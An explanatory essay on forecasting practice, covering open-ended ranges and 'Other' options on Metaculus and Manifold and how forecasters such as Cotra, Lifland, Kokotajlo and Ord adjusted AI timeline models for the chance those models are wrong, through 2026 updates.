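On questions about a number or a date, forecasters spread their probability over a range whose ends may be open or closed. A closed end suits a quantity that cannot go further, such as a 100% share of the vote. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell question writers to choose an open end if there is even a small chance of a result beyond it. In one Metaculus example, the range for US core inflation in 2021 stopped at 6.5%, and the actual figure was higher. In another question, about when SpaceX's Super Heavy booster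 would fly, the last date in the range passed without a flight.

Metaculus requires every forecast to include a small reserve. According to its instructions for programmers, a forecast must put at least 0.1% beyond each open end of the range. It must also spread at least 1% evenly across the range itself, so no date in the range gets zero. When a result falls beyond an open end, the site scores only the total probability the forecaster put there. If a question asks when an AI capability will arrive and its range ends in 2050, two forecasters who put the same total probability after 2050 would get the same score if the capability had not arrived by then, even if one expected it in 2051 and the other expected it never to arrive.

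Multiple-choice questions can have an "Other" option, and the sample forecast in the same instructions gives it 20%, with 50% on "Democratic" and 30% on "Republican". Metaculus scores only the probability given to the winning option, so a forecaster gets full credit for "Other" without guessing what it will be. One of its scores is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's. By that score, raising "Other" from 1% to 10% for the whole life of a question loses about 9.5 points if a named option wins and gains about 230 if "Other" does.

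In *Forecast Categorical and Threshold Questions*, the company FutureSearch says that question writers need an "Other" if they can imagine a headline that fits none of the listed options. This test catches only the possibilities that the writer can imagine, and the fault-tree experiments suggest these will be too few.

Someone may think of another option after forecasting has begun. Metaculus' guidelines have no separate rule for adding one, but they strongly discourage any change to an open question because it could affect forecasts already made. Manifold, a site where users bet play money on outcomes, lets people add answers to some questions. A Manifold user explains in a comment that such questions must include an "other" answer. Anyone who bet on "other" before answer C was added was also betting on C, so a fair system must keep that bet covering C, just as a forecaster would take C's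 probability out of the catch-all.

A list does not need an "other" when several of its outcomes can happen together, because their probabilities do not have to total 100%. A Manifold question about AI in 2026, for example, has answers that can come true in the same year, such as a new high score on a mathematics benchmark and the solution of a Millennium Prize problem with AI's help.

Metaculus does not score a question whose terms fail. It resolves the question as "Ambiguous" if the facts are unclear, and since April 2023 it has annulled questions where the facts are clear but the question's wording did not cover them. A forecaster on Metaculus therefore gains nothing by reserving probability for this outcome, and should forecast as if the terms will hold. Someone using the forecast to make a decision may still care about the chance that they won't.

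Some AI questions, such as Metaculus' *Will OpenAI have triggered its 'Assist Clause'*, have no "other" option for a reserve. The clause is a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project comes close to building human-level AI first. Each date is a separate yes-or-no question, and the forecasts were about 12% for before 2026 and 25% for before 2031. A forecaster who thinks OpenAI might rewrite its charter or merge with the other project has to work out from the rules whether each would count as a yes. Doubt about possibilities that nobody has imagined also has to go into either "yes" or "no".

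Neither Metaculus nor Manifold appears to have published a count of how often "other" wins. The *Scores FAQ* gives typical scores for yes-or-no questions and for questions about numbers and dates, but its entry for multiple-choice questions is "no data yet". So we have no measured failure rate to compare with the 4% break-even point. Forecasters who want one have to count the results of similar past questions themselves, as Steinhardt did with 18 weeks of basketball scores.

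## AI timelines: which way should doubt about the model move the date?

Nobody can count how often models of AI timelines fail, because most of the events they predict are still in the future. A forecaster who doubts a model still has to decide which dates should get the probability set aside for the model being wrong. In the best-known timeline of the early 2020s, that probability could only go on later dates.

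### A reserve that could only mean delay

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Nobody knew how much computation that would take, so she used six estimates based on the human brain and its evolution. A summary by the research group Epoch AI lists all six.

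| Basis of the estimate | Operations needed (median) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| A brain-sized network that learns from feedback within minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| A brain-sized network that needs hours or days for feedback | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| A brain-sized network that needs weeks or years for feedback | 10^37 | 20% |
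| All the computation in brains since neurons evolved | 10^41 | 10% |
| All six estimates are much too low | Higher still | 10% |

If all six estimates are too low, training takes more computation and AI arrives later, so reserving 10% for that possibility could only delay the date. Cotra set aside no probability for all six being too high, because the lowest already seemed too low. That estimate implied a good chance that the computation used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, would be enough for transformative AI.

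Her model gave a 47% chance of transformative AI before 2050 and a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050. The reserve had little effect on either figure. Even if none of it fell before 2050, dropping it would have raised the 47% only to 52% and moved the median to about 2049.

The serious error was in the forecast for effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Cotra expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective by Scott Alexander. Most of the gap came from algorithms, whose efficiency tripled each year instead of growing 1.3-fold. GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, used about 10^23 operations, and Cotra's middle estimates were roughly a trillion times higher. Covering that distance takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold annual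 growth and about 12 at 10.7-fold.

Cotra had also made a second allowance for doubt, which again moved her dates later. Her main source on algorithms found that the computation needed for one image-recognition task halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. She suspected that progress towards transformative AI would be slower than on a narrow, well-defined task, so she assumed a halving every two to three years. She admitted that she had spent less time on this input than on any other, and that some readers might prefer to adjust it towards faster progress. Those readers would have been right, because the real rate was well above even 1.7-fold a year.

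The 10% was reserved for doubt about how much computation AI needs, so it could not cover this error, which was about how fast effective compute would grow. Making that reserve larger would have made the forecast worse. The structure of the model held up fairly well. When John Crox put newer figures into a 2023 version by Tom Davidson, its median moved from 2043 to 2030. But Cotra's model included too little uncertainty about its parameters. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had pointed out that it used single values for algorithmic efficiency and the price of computation where it needed ranges. Partly as a result, it gave less than 10% probability to dates as early as the median forecast when Alexander was writing.

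### Later, both ways, or very broad

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when an "automated coder" that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company will arrive. The model extrapolates the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete at a given success rate.

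Eli Lifland's inputs to this model gave a median of late 2030. His all-things-considered forecast was later, mid 2032, mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and a shortage of training data might slow progress. He also moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085.

Lifland had done the same with the model behind *AI 2027*. The model's median date for a "superhuman coder", a similar milestone, was December 2028, but he chose 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that the model might rest on a confusion or leave something out, and that other methods pointed to later dates overall. In the formula for a doubtful model, this means his fallback was later than the model's answer. By December 2025 he thought 2030 had been the better forecast. He was presumably judging by his newer model, since no superhuman coder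 had yet arrived. He wanted to allow less for unknown errors in the newer model because his team had tested it more thoroughly.

Lifland also moved the date earlier for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In January 2026, his median was about a year and a half earlier than the model's. The model left out the help that AI could give in designing and making chips and in the wider economy, and he expected this help to speed up the later stages.

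Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the model, used his own inputs and kept the resulting median. His intuition and some private information suggested earlier dates, while general caution suggested later ones. He also thought AI might struggle to learn continually, or to learn from as little data as people do. He therefore widened the forecast at both ends, with about a 9% chance of dramatic developments by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that AI able to do almost everything would still not exist in 2050.

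Toby Ord argued in 2026 that forecasters who give a narrow range of dates give too little credit to equally well-informed experts who disagree with them, since those experts turn out to see things more clearly about half the time. Many of those experts have broad forecasts themselves. Ord's own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. The interval extends 9 years before the median and 88 years after it because such AI can't arrive before today.

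Disagreement among experts is a good reason to forecast a wide range of dates, but it does not determine where the median should be. Experts read the same papers and follow the same trends, so their forecasts can all be too late or all be too early. Averaging the forecasts does not remove that shared error, though a wide enough range may still include the right date.

The best reason to move a median is a specific idea of what the model leaves out. A model's dates will be too early if it omits obstacles, such as a shortage of data, and too late if it omits routes to AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, made the second argument against Cotra's report, saying that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. Cotra thought her model overstated the chance of AI in the near term, because of unforeseen bottlenecks, and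 understated it in the long term, because researchers would find other paths. Those two corrections would narrow a forecast, whereas Kokotajlo and Ord widened theirs.

### Fixing the model instead

Moving a date by a year or two is a poor substitute for finding the fault in a model. In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal went through the code behind *AI 2027* and found several. The most important concerned a curve to which the forecasters gave about 40% of the weight. It started with a time horizon of 15 minutes that doubled in 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The total time for an endless series of doublings is then

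4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

So the time horizon becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting value. An AI that could do only a nanosecond of work in 2025 would still pass every threshold before 2030. The original model also treated the 10% as certain, although the result depended heavily on it.

titotal then fitted two curves to METR's measurements, each with three adjustable numbers. They matched the past about equally well, but one gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a time horizon of a few months. With only 11 data points, the measurements could not show which was right. titotal declined to offer another model and recommended plans that work across a wide range of outcomes.

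Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that titotal had found real mistakes and paid a $500 bounty for them. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They also defended publishing the least bad model available, because it shows readers where the estimates come from and lets others criticise and build on it. At first they didn't expect the critique to move their median much, but they later added that it plausibly would. In July 2025 Lifland moved his median for human-level AI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

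A larger revision followed in December. With typical inputs, the predicted date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About one year of that delay came from slower growth in computation and staff, another from the need for computation to run experiments, and a third from changes to other inputs. The remaining two years came from a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before the superhuman coder arrived. The old model had left out diminishing returns to research and contained a bug.

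The rebuilt model therefore moved the date about three times as far as Lifland's allowance for unknown errors had. Most of the changes moved it in the same direction as his allowance, which supports his guess about the direction. They also show that an allowance of ordinary size makes up for little of the error in a model with faults this big.

### When doubt becomes reassurance

A reader who learns that a model of fast AI progress is full of mistakes may conclude that AI is far away. Astral Codex Ten calls this the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy". Critics of Cotra's report noticed that it might be wrong and kept believing that nothing unusual would happen soon, but the report's date turned out to be too late.

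The fallacy is to fall back on a distant date without examining the reasons for it. Someone who treats a model's faults as a reason to expect a distant date must be getting that date from somewhere else. They may have good grounds for it, such as the long history of premature predictions about AI, but they need to state those grounds and say how much weight they give them. Ord makes a similar point about governments. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't erupt just because that is also plausible.

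### Forecasts that have resolved

Most of the dates in these timelines are still ahead, but many shorter-term forecasts about AI have resolved. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by several groups, including the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, of which he is a member. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

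| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
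| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median AI researcher, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by more. He attributes his errors partly to hedging. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between it and the older trend. That is a sensible way to treat an uncertain trend, but the faster one continued, so giving weight to the slower one made his forecasts worse.

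These misses are weaker evidence than five independent tests would be, because the same burst of progress caused them all. They also cover only a year or two, while much of the probability a timeline leaves for "something else" is for later decades. Most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far. Doubt that AI's abilities will quickly change the economy is therefore a better reason for later dates than doubt about the abilities themselves.

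*AI 2027* at first erred the other way, by predicting progress that was too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised that estimate to about 75%. So in 2025, forecasters who used the scenario as a model would have done well to move their dates later, and those who used the typical superforecaster's view to move theirs earlier.

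### How the forecasts moved in 2026

Lifland and Kokotajlo have both moved their dates earlier since December 2025. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained that coding agents had improved faster than they expected and that METR's time horizon was doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved the dates again in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

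| Median date for an automated coder | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Mid 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid 2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In August, Kokotajlo's 80% interval ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. By then the group had three methods for estimating what an automated coder would require, and they gave similar dates. The forecasters found this somewhat encouraging, although all three methods fed into the same wider model.

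Within three months, a new estimate of AI progress was far above what that model had predicted. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. All of them now expect AI to surpass the best human researchers at AI research in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

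If they are right, Lifland's December 2025 allowance for unknown errors moved his forecast in the wrong direction. Kokotajlo's median was also too late, but he at least added probability to early dates. The rebuilt model did no better. Its largest correction reduced the effect of AI on AI research, which METR's estimate suggests is larger than the new model allowed.

Other forecasters doubt that one estimate about one company can support such a large change. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR measured only progress in automating AI research, while people with long timelines mostly expect the delay to come afterwards, for example in collecting data from other fields. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations from benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google on the real tasks that AI completes at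 80% success. The extrapolated time horizons were 33 and 41 times longer than those the companies observed. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo gives a probability of more than 50% to AI improving itself beyond every human expert before 2029, while the researcher Ege Erdil gives about 20% and has a median date of 2040 for full automation.

Some published dates also leave out part of the probability of delay. The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. Predicting when AI will actually arrive requires adding the chance of a slowdown, and the forecasters' past success may be little help in estimating it. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) notes that Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the years to 2026 was mostly right about technology but mostly wrong about politics.

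A forecast can also leave out the "later or never" share by assuming that AI will reach the level in question this century. Suppose a survey makes that assumption and an expert answers with a median of 2050. If the expert also sees a 20% chance that AI won't reach the level by 2100, the chance they give it of doing so by 2050 is only half of the remaining 80%, or 40%. Without the assumption, their median would be later than 2050.
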